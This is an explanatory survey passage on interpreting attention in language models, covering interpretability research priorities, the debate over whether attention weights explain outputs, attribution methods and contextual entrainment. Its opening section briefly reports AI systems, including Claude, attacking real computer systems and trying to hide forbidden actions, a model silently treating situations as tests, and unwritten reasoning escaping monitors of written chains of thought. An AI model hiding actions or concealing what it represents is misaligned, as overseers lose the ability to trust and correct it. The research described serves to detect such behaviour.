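Luger and colleagues were optimistic about interpreting attention after the four case studies. They had found clear examples of most of the obstacles without much searching, and thought researchers could now design methods to handle them. Seven months later, in December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from seeking complete explanations of neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old aim as breaking a network into interpretable parts and working out how they produce its behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared this goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The team now concentrates on research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, and on describing how models think at other levels of detail.

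Lindsey points to current safety needs. Newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems including Claude have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to find out why.

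Tools that translate a model's internal state into words can help with such work. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to describe a vector in ordinary language and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped to reveal cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Applied to the Ivory Coast text, such a tool might reveal that the vector at "a" contained information about Zambia, but it would not identify which head put that information there or which head used it.

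Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly and measuring the results.

Some researchers still expect a fuller understanding. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. For instance, a neuron in an image model that responded to both animal faces and the fronts of cars turned out to respond to pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning, up from the 1.7 per cent that he could interpret in 2023. His argument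 concerns neurons, but a better description of the answer-selection head may also show that its apparent mixture of behaviours is a single behaviour.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, even if researchers can make sense of part of it. The head that stops connecting years after 1986 is a small example of this problem. The optimism in the HeadVis study is compatible with the change of priorities, because the optimism is about what researchers may eventually be able to explain and the change is about what will be useful soon. In the investigations Lindsey describes, researchers often ask which parts of the context drove a particular decision, and they can answer that without a complete description of any head.

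## Do attention weights show which words drove the output?

Attention weights alone are an unreliable guide to which words drove an output. They still contain useful evidence, and a method that learns which attention heads to rely on can predict the effect of removing words about as well as dozens of actual removals. Researchers came to this view after a debate that began in 2019. Many language models were then still recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary, with a single attention layer added on top. Papers often printed a text with the most attended words highlighted and treated those words as the reason for the model's output.

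An explanation is faithful if it reflects what caused the output. It is plausible if it looks sensible to people. Highlighting "waste" in a hostile film review is plausible, but the argument was about whether it is also faithful, that is, whether the word "pulled" the model in the sense of influencing its output.

### The argument of 2019

Jain and Wallace (*Attention is not Explanation*, 2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks that read text in both directions. The tasks included judging film reviews, telling hockey posts from baseball posts, and recognising diabetic patients from hospital notes.

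For the first test, they ranked the words of each text in three ways. The first ranking used the attention weights. The second used gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a very small change in each word when the attention weights are held fixed. The third used leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when each word is removed in turn. They compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Where the table gives two figures, there is one for each of the task's two classes.

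| Task | Attention and gradients, recurrent network | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent network | Attention and gradients, each word processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Questions about news stories | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

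In the recurrent networks, attention agreed only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed better with each other on almost every task, so noise in the rankings can't fully explain attention's weak agreement with them.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words, and the prediction often barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large share. They then searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed a classification by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had concentrated on "waste". Alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, and the two words can't both be mainly responsible for it. The clearest exception was patients with diabetes, whose notes contained a few words that strongly indicated the diagnosis. Moving attention off those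 words changed the prediction.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights show which inputs matter to the attention layer itself. They trained networks to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings. Then they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

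One study of networks that attended to whole sentences compared removing the most attended sentence with removing a random one. In 8 to 12 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, only removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted class. In 84 to 90 per cent, neither removal changed it. A text about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic, so removing one may not change the prediction.

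They therefore also removed weights in order of size until the predicted class changed. A good ranking puts the decisive inputs first, so it needs few removals. Removing the largest weights first took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each one usually took fewer still. In every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Often the class changed only after they had removed many small weights as well, so the few highlighted words were not the reason for the decision.

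Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but disputed what Jain and Wallace had concluded from the alternative weights. They argued that attention can provide one explanation without providing the only one. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of 179 weights will produce the same number. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had disconnected the weights from the part of the network that computes them and altered them by hand, separately for each text, when nobody had shown that a trained network would produce such weights.

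Wiegreffe and Pinter also thought the tests lacked baselines, so they supplied three. The first was a network that had to attend evenly to every word. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, against 0.942 with learned attention, and 0.960 on a news task, against 0.964. Attention contributes almost nothing to these tasks, so they can't show whether it explains anything. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both, including the hockey task, which had produced the weakest correlations in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

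For the second baseline, they retrained the same network from eight random starting points. On short film-review sentences, the attention weights were much the same each time. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so it is less surprising that one can construct very different weights for those patients.

The third baseline tested whether the weights would help a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours and combines the results using weights it is given. To create a proper alternative, Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a complete recurrent network to make nearly the same predictions as the original, but with attention weights as different as possible.

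| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights contain real information about which words are useful. It did much worse with the rival's weights on three of the four tasks, and on film reviews it did worse with them than when every word was weighted equally. This is good evidence against the claim that attention weights are arbitrary. But a word can be useful for a task in general without having driven a particular output, so the weak correlations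 are still a reason to doubt that attention weights show which words drove an output.

### Why different weights can give the same answer

The arithmetic of a weighted average accounts for many of these results. Take a classifier with one attention layer, and let c be the score the classifier would give if all the attention went to one token. The actual score L is then the average of the c values, weighted by the attention weights a. If one removes token j and rescales the remaining weights, the score falls by

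a_j/(1 − a_j) × (c_j − L)

The effect depends on the token's weight, but also on how far its content differs from the average the classifier already has. Here is an example in which L is 1.4:

| Token | Attention weight | c | Fall in the score if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.1 | −4 | −0.60 |

Token C has a third of B's weight but more than twice B's effect, in the opposite direction. If every token had the same c, neither removing one token nor rearranging the weights would change the output. For this classifier, the gradient with respect to a token's weight is that token's c, so Serrano and Smith's gradient ranking used information that the weights don't contain.

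Recurrent networks make the c values more alike, because the vector at each position contains information from the rest of the text. Jain and Wallace suspected that this caused their weak correlations, and the higher correlations for networks that process each word separately support that explanation. Serrano and Smith tested this by limiting how far information could travel before the attention layer. When each word could draw only on its two neighbours on either side, the class changed after fewer removals. When words couldn't exchange information at all, it changed after even fewer, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

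*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) mathematically compares attention weights with other explanations for a transformer classifier with one attention layer. It derives formulas for gradient explanations and for LIME, a method that removes random sets of words and fits a simple model to the outputs. Both depend on the value vectors and the final classifier as well as the attention weights. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't show that a word such as token C counted against the answer.

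Methods like LIME give each word a score and predict the output by adding up the scores of the words present. This is a mathematical problem because transformers of a standard, simplified kind can't compute such a sum, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. Attention computes a weighted average, which stays the same when a one-word input is repeated ten times, whereas a sum would become ten times as large. Their alternative gives each word two numbers, one for how strongly it competes for weight and one for what it contributes. These play the same roles as the attention score and c in the simple classifier.

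### What carries over to transformers

The correlations and removal counts from 2019 describe the networks tested, and none of the three studies tested a transformer. Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently. Changing attention weights by hand is also different in a transformer, because changing them in an early layer alters the queries and keys of later layers. And a language model chooses among many thousands of possible tokens, so it is harder to change its attention without affecting the output somewhere.

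The argument about mixing does apply to transformers, and more strongly, because a transformer mixes words again in every layer, while a recurrent network with one attention layer mixes them once before attending. In the Ivory Coast example, even if we had known exactly which positions the head used, we would have identified "a" and missed "chikumbuso".

Researchers have tried three main ways to make attention weights better show which words drove the output. The simplest, which Kobayashi and colleagues applied to BERT, multiplies each weight by the length of the vector it scales. In the small Qwen model, this improved the match between attention and the output's sensitivity to very small changes, but that is weaker evidence about the effect of deleting a word.

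A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction. If the c values in the table are one-number vectors, the products of weight and length for A, B and C are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The repaired measure still ranks C last, although removing C has a larger effect than removing B.

The second repair, attention rollout, follows attention through the layers. Suppose the final position gives 0.5 of its attention to position 7, and in the layer below, position 7 gives 0.8 of its attention to "Zambia". Rollout multiplies the two to credit "Zambia" with 0.4 along that route, then adds the credit from all the other routes. It could in principle find a word that the last layer never attends to. But it assumes that attention alone determines what each position contains.

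*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests rollout on BERT, using short film-review sentences and full reviews. It compares rollout's scores with the effect of masking each token in turn, and also tests two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the output to the words, dividing the credit at each step among that step's inputs. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes credit only through the value vectors, while AttnLRP passes half the credit through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

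The second pair of columns shows the results of removing many tokens, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones. A large gap between the two results means the method separates important words from unimportant ones.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, sentences | Correlation with leave-one-out, full reviews | Gap, sentences | Gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
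| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout is almost no help in predicting the effect of removing a single word. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, does no better. CP-LRP predicts these effects best. It uses the attention weights to work out what the heads moved, but doesn't explain why the weights had the values they did. You et al. found that leaving the weights unexplained helped most in the middle and later layers.

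The full reviews also show a weakness in leave-one-out, the reference for the correlations. On the other test, CP-LRP's gap is more than twice as large as leave-one-out's. A long review usually gives its verdict several times, so removing any one word changes little, and leave-one-out may underrate all the words that express the verdict. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that heads that can replace each other cause the same problem, as in the hydra effect. Researchers who claim that a word influenced an output should therefore report what else was present when they removed it.

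### Learning which heads to trust

The third repair starts from the fact that heads do different jobs. Averaging the attention of all heads gives a head that copies answers the same say as one that tracks line breaks. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient θ for each head. A word's score is

Σ θ_h × (attention from the answer to the word in head h)

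where the sum runs over all heads in all layers, and the attention is averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients, the method, called AT2,

1. takes an answer that the model has written,
2. hides a random half of the source tokens from every head,
3. records how probable the same answer now is, and
4. adjusts the coefficients so that the total score of the remaining tokens rises and falls with that probability.

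Training uses 2,000 answers with 32 random removals each, which takes 64,000 runs of the model. After that, the method can use attention weights alone to score how much each word influenced a new answer, in less than half the time of one run.

In one example, Phi-3.5-mini takes a report of an American football game as input and generates the statement that a player kicked field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. The head with the highest coefficient attends to the relevant parts of the report, but the average over all heads is highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

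Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring words or sentences and measuring how much less probable the answer became. They also removed words or sentences at random and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower that probability most. On summaries and questions about documents, AT2 beat both average attention and gradients for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Average attention did especially poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate model to each answer, which takes at least 32 removals each time. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as ones learned from the task itself.

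Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to improve a model's answers. On a dataset where only two of the supplied passages are relevant, they discarded the lower-scoring passages and asked the question again. The model answered better than it had with all the passages.

AT2 predicts the effect of a removal by adding up scores, although Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can't exactly compute such a sum. These are compatible because AT2 only has to predict which removals from a particular text do more damage, and a sum can rank those fairly well without reproducing the model's output for every possible text.

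These results support using attention as evidence, but an ordinary attention plot is not enough. The coefficients come from removals, and without them nobody would know which heads are informative. A high coefficient also doesn't prove that the head itself carried the information. The head might attend to the right number while another head copies it, and the scores would predict the effects of removals just as well. Finding out which head carried the information requires changing the head, as Kamath and colleagues did in the Aunt Sally case.

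Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with similar success. Measuring the effect of removing text directly is also starting to take less computation for such models. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one step of the question or the reasoning at a time and measure how much less probable each later step becomes. One run of the model gives the effect of a deletion on every later step, so a text with 40 steps needs about 40 runs. On school mathematics problems, their scores predicted the model's behaviour up to 15 to 30 per cent better than an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time.

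Such a test covers only the steps the model wrote. Even if a deletion makes a step improbable, the model might still have written an equivalent one in different words. To check, researchers have to let the model continue from the altered text many times, which takes far more computation.

### More attention to function words

All these methods compare attention with the effect of removing something. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (July 2026), Dangal and Shakya instead changed the attention itself in models that generate text. They started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays, collecting information from nearby words and passing it along the sentence. If so, and if attention shows how much a model relies on these tokens, giving them more attention should help the model use earlier context.

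In one experiment, researchers added a fixed bias to the attention score of every function token, in all heads and layers. With the largest bias, 2, average attention to function tokens five tokens back rose by 16 per cent in OPT-1.3B and 24 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Overall, the models did not get better at using earlier context.

| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
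| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm, up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Average gain of 1.6 points at 10–30 tokens and loss of 0.3 at 40–90; about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model is doing but does not control how well it uses context. The evidence is limited. All the models have fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, and two seeds are too few to establish the harm to the larger Llama model. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the disappointing results came at distances of 40 to 90. Other tokens, such as the attention sink, may have absorbed the extra attention at those distances.

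The intervention may also have been weaker than it sounds. A bias of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without a bias, which would normally raise attention by much more than 24 per cent. The rise could be this small if function tokens already had about 80 per cent of the attention, or if the reported average includes tokens that received no bias. The second explanation fits the starting values, which nearly match the average attention to all tokens at that distance.

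A separate experiment compared models on a memory test. Each text stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0 per cent of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 58.5 per cent. Between 5 and 80 tokens back, average attention fell by 82 per cent in OPT and by 90 per cent in Llama, so the model whose attention declined less did better on the test. This seems to count against Dangal and Shakya's view that a decline in attention with distance doesn't predict retrieval, although they present the comparison as their best evidence for it. Their view is better supported by the fact that both models did better at longer distances, where attention was lower. But the spacing between the facts also changed with distance, which could account for the improvement.

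Dangal and Shakya find signs that function words matter in some models. In OPT, replacing prepositions with line breaks hurt predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances, compared with none of 21 in the smaller Llama model. They infer that function words help through the information stored at their positions rather than the attention they receive. The two can't be completely separated, because a later position can read what is stored at an earlier one only by attending to it. A more careful conclusion is that the model already gave these positions enough attention, and giving them more didn't help.

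Their result is still a useful warning for methods that save memory by discarding the tokens with the least accumulated attention, because a token that receives little attention can hold information that later predictions depend on.

### Finding influential words by adjusting attention

Attention-bias optimisation also adds numbers to attention scores, and it finds the words an output depends on. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues arrived at this method through an experiment. They hid three sentences in a long, irrelevant text, each giving a different password ("Yin", "Vin" or "Kin"), and asked a model for the password. The model answered "Yin". As they increased a bias on the attention scores of the "Vin" sentence, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14 to 40 per cent, and the model's answer changed to "Vin".

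The method gives every input token its own bias, the same in all heads and layers, and adjusts the biases to maximize the probability of a chosen output token. A penalty on the biases limits increases for tokens that don't help. Each token's final bias is its score.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on a text with only one hidden password. Only the instructions, the password sentence and the question can matter to the answer, so a good method should give these parts most of the total score. In LLaMA-2-7B, with a 1,000-token text, attention-bias optimisation gave them 42 per cent and AT2 21 per cent. With 4,000 tokens, the figures fell to 19 and 7 per cent.

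Most of the fall comes from the larger number of irrelevant tokens in longer texts, although Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a failure of existing methods. The relevant parts make up about 75 tokens in every text, while the number of irrelevant tokens rises from about 925 to 3,925. Per token, AT2 scored the relevant parts 3.3 times as high as the rest in the shorter text and 3.7 times as high in the longer one. For attention-bias optimisation, the ratio rose from about 9 to 12. Neither method got worse at distinguishing relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, but the small scores given to thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. The methods are therefore better at finding the most important words than the percentages suggest, but adding up their scores over long passages could be badly misleading.

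A test of what happens when one deletes the lowest-scoring tokens is closer to practical use. It gave these accuracies for Qwen3-14B on questions about Wikipedia articles:

| Share of tokens deleted | Equal scores for all tokens | Size of gradient | AT2 | Attention-bias optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 45.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90 per cent | 3.6 | 41.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95 per cent | 0.0 | 10.1 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
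| 97 per cent | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

All three real methods can identify half the text as unnecessary, but attention-bias optimisation is clearly best when only a small part may remain. However, it has to run a new optimisation for each output, and Zhang and colleagues report that its results vary between runs.

This success is compatible with Dangal and Shakya's null result. In the simple classifier, a small bias on token j changes the output score at a rate of

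a_j × (c_j − L)

per unit of bias. More attention therefore has an effect only if the token's content differs from what the head already gets on average. The sentence with the password "Vin" differs a great deal from the rest of the text in what it implies about the answer. Function words are a large and varied group, and if their average content is close to L, extra attention to all of them changes almost nothing. Dangal and Shakya chose which tokens to raise by their grammatical type, before knowing whether it would help. Attention-bias optimisation chooses them by their effect on one particular output. Both results fit the view that attention is a real cause of what a model writes, and that its effect depends on what the attended positions contain.

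Zhang and colleagues also used a bias to correct mistakes. In one problem, 20 per cent of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25 per cent of the *remaining* students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. A model overlooked "remaining" and answered 55 per cent for hip-hop. When they raised attention to that word, the model gave the right answer, 60 per cent. They did the same for 50 problems the model had misread, choosing the neglected words by hand, and the model then solved 45. Estimating fairly how much the choice of word mattered would require applying the same bias to other words, since some of the answers might have changed anyway.

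Removing a word tests whether the model relied on it, whereas raising attention to the word tests whether the model would give a certain output if it relied on the word more. In the dance problem, the model answered wrongly because "remaining" had too little influence, but attention-bias optimisation with "60" as its target could still give that word a high score. To find out what drove an answer, one should therefore use the model's actual answer as the target, then check the highest-scoring words by removing them.

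## Can an input sway the output whatever its relevance?

Including a random word in a prompt makes a language model more likely to produce that word, often 10 to 100 times as likely, even if the word has nothing to do with the question. Most such words start out so improbable that the model's answer stays the same, but the word still influences the output in the strict sense, because the output probabilities change when researchers change the input.

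### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, named this effect contextual entrainment. They took simple facts from a public dataset and put a short context in front of a question about each one. For the prompt "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the contexts looked like this:

| Type of context | Example | Word they tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
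| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

Adding the context raised the tracked word's logit in every setting, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. Without the context, these words typically had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. A word that starts at 1 in 10,000 and becomes 100 times as likely still has a probability of only one per cent.

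The random words matter most for the argument, because no fact or rule of language links "Promotion" to mangoes. Ordinary induction can't explain the rise either, because it needs an earlier copy of the current token and the context here is a single word. Meaning still affects the size of the effect, since false statements raised the tracked word more than true ones did.

Irrelevant and random contexts also slightly lowered the logit of the right answer, except in the instruction-tuned model. Related contexts sometimes helped. For example, Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but after a sentence about the main language of Russia, its top candidates included "Spanish". The added sentence makes clear that the answer should be the name of a language, though it doesn't contain the answer itself.

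To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads an on/off switch. They then trained the switches to increase the right answer's lead over the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this selected 36 heads. The table shows averages on test questions not used in the search.

| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, with context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, with context |
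|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right capital | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting capital | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting capital | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the heads on, the context raised the distracting capital's logit by 4.2 points, making it about 70 times as likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change. With the heads off, the context hardly affected it. Turning them off lowered accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most 3 percentage points. The right capital still had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, and even with the distraction it was typically about 2,000 times as likely as the distracting one. An input can therefore have a large and highly significant influence on a word's probability without changing the model's top prediction.

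In some prompts, wrong answers rank closer to the top. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model had to name the capital of Nigeria. Its second most likely token was "Berlin" and its fourth was "Moscow". Turning off the 36 heads moved them to 53rd and 68th place. "Berlin" doesn't appear in the prompt, so these heads do more than make the model repeat words. They also seem to pass on something the model recalled about Germany.

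### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues searched for entrainment heads separately for each type of fact and found between 30 and 110 each time. Because the sets differed, they concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. However, two studies from 2026 found a core set of heads shared across relations.

Zheng and Shi (*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, 2026) tested 19 relations by adding a statement before the one to be completed, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They kept only prompts where the right answer led without the added statement and lost at least 0.5 points of its lead with it. About 76 per cent of their test prompts qualified, but only 49 per cent of those about attributes such as colour and size. They then turned off 80 of Llama-3.1-8B's attention heads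 and measured how much of the lost lead came back, where 1 means all of it.

| How they chose the heads | Share of the lead restored |
|---|---|
| Search on all relations together | 1.46 |
| Search on the relation being tested | 1.40 |
| Search on its family of relations | 1.31 |
| The same family search, without the shared heads | 0.96 |
| Heads that the separate searches rarely found | 0.08 |

Random sets of heads restored nothing. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 were also found in at least one search on a single relation, and Zheng and Shi found generally the same results in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The relation still matters, since heads found on one relation worked best on that relation and next best on similar ones.

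Values above 1 mean that turning off the heads did more than cancel the distraction. The search selects for any increase in the right answer's lead, even past its original size, so some of these heads may lower that lead for reasons unrelated to the distraction. The added statement also has the same wording as the question, so the 80 heads could include some that complete patterns, even though entrainment by a random word doesn't require a pattern.

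In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that in six versions of three models, whole sentences became more likely after appearing in the prompt. The average log-probability per token rose by 2.02, which makes each token about 7.5 times as likely. Turning off the attention heads found by at least half of their separate searches (2 to 4 per cent of all heads) reduced the rise to 1.11. Turning off random sets of the same size left it at 2.01, while turning off the heads found for the specific relation reduced it to 0.05.

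The shared heads appear to matter less here than in Zheng and Shi's study, possibly because the two studies turned off different numbers of heads. Zheng and Shi turned off 80, nearly 8 per cent of the model's heads. Turning off only 40 restored 0.72 of the lead, and turning off 20 restored 0.21.

Induction probably also contributes to the sentence figures. Liu and Chu score a sentence one token at a time, giving the model the sentence so far. After the first few tokens, the model is partway through a sentence that already appears in the prompt, so induction heads can copy the rest.

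It is unclear whether larger models resist entrainment better. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied next-token predictions in two older families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens. Liu and Chu tested whole sentences in 20 mostly newer models with up to 72 billion parameters and found almost the reverse, with larger models less prone to repeating a true but irrelevant sentence and slightly more prone to repeating a false one. The studies measure different things, and only the first isolates single tokens.

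Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely, and here the context did change answers. A true statement about another subject lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79 to 45 per cent, but the instruction-tuned version's only from 79 to 73 per cent. Entrainment can't explain all such losses. In a similar test of the base Gemma-2-9B, the context cut accuracy from 62 to 8 per cent. Turning off the shared heads halved the entrainment but raised accuracy only to 9 per cent, less than turning off random heads did. The added sentence may have changed how this model continues the text, for example by making it write something other than an answer.

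### When a prompt contradicts a stored fact

In most of these experiments the context concerns a different subject from the question, so the two don't conflict. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) created a conflict by giving GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They used only facts that the model completes correctly without the first sentence. With that sentence included, the model favoured the prompt's version over the stored fact in 96 per cent of cases. "Redefine" arguably makes "Google" the right answer, so this result doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

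Multiplying what a head or feed-forward network adds to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the logits gives its approximate contribution to each token's logit. Ortu and colleagues subtract a component's contribution to "Apple" from its contribution to "Google". If the result is positive, the component favours the prompt, and if it is negative, the component favours the stored fact. These invented numbers show how the contributions can combine:

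| Component | Adds to "Google" | Adds to "Apple" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy from the prompt | 9 | 2 |
| Components that recall the fact | 3 | 7 |
| Heads that suppress the prompt's word | −4 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 9 |

"Apple" wins narrowly in this example, but "Google" would win 12 to 9 without the suppressing heads. The stored fact can win without any head adding more to "Apple".

In GPT-2 small, information about Apple is strongest at "iPhone" in the early layers, and information about Google at the word "Google". Attention then moves both to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The attention blocks contribute more to Google's lead than the feed-forward networks do.

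The most active heads all attend strongly to the word "Google", whichever answer they make more likely. Those that make the factual answer more likely do so mainly by lowering Google's logit, as in the third row of the table. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reports that heads in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B divide into the same two groups, and that the factual answer again prevails because heads suppress the alternative.

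Two heads can therefore give "Google" the same large attention weight, although one makes the word more likely and the other less likely. If a suppressing head attends to "Google" even more, the word becomes less likely still. Ortu and colleagues made this kind of change by multiplying a few attention weights after softmax and leaving the others as they were, which substantially shifted the balance toward the stored facts.

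Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had earlier shifted the balance between memorised and in-context answers by scaling whole heads. Using prompts that named the wrong capital for a country, they looked for heads that consistently favoured either the memorised city or the one in the prompt. They chose one of each kind, a "memory head" and an "in-context head", and multiplied each head's output by a factor to strengthen or weaken it.

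"Memory head" may be the wrong name for some of these heads. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that in Pythia-1.4B, strengthening the heads that support the fact never raised the share of factual answers above 20 per cent. The paper considers whether such heads suppress copying in general, even when the copied statement is true. They would then favour the fact only because the statement in the prompt is false. A true statement in the prompt would test this. If the heads suppress copying in general, strengthening them should make "Apple" less likely after "iPhone was developed by Apple".

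### Forbidden words

"Don't mention elephants" contains the word "elephants", so contextual entrainment should make that word more likely. A model trained to follow instructions should also have learned to avoid it. The entrainment experiments contain no prohibitions, so they can't tell us which effect is larger, but the same method would work. It needs at least four versions of a prompt:

1. one that doesn't mention elephants,
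2. one that forbids the word,
3. one of the same length that mentions elephants without forbidding anything, and
4. one that forbids the word by description, such as "the largest land animal".

If the word is more likely in the second version than in the first, the ban has backfired. Comparing the second with the third shows how much the instruction itself helps, and comparing it with the fourth shows how much naming the word hurts. A single transcript in which a model uses a forbidden word can't separate these effects, because the task may have called for the word anyway, and the model might have used it more often without the ban.

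### Does emotional wording draw attention?

People who add "This is very important to my career" to a prompt are usually following *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 11 such sentences, called the method EmotionPrompt, and tested it with six models. They report relative improvements of 8 per cent on a set of simple tasks called Instruction Induction and 115 per cent on harder tasks from BIG-Bench. The underlying averages are less impressive. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 means random guessing and 100 means human expert level.

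| Tasks and prompts | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
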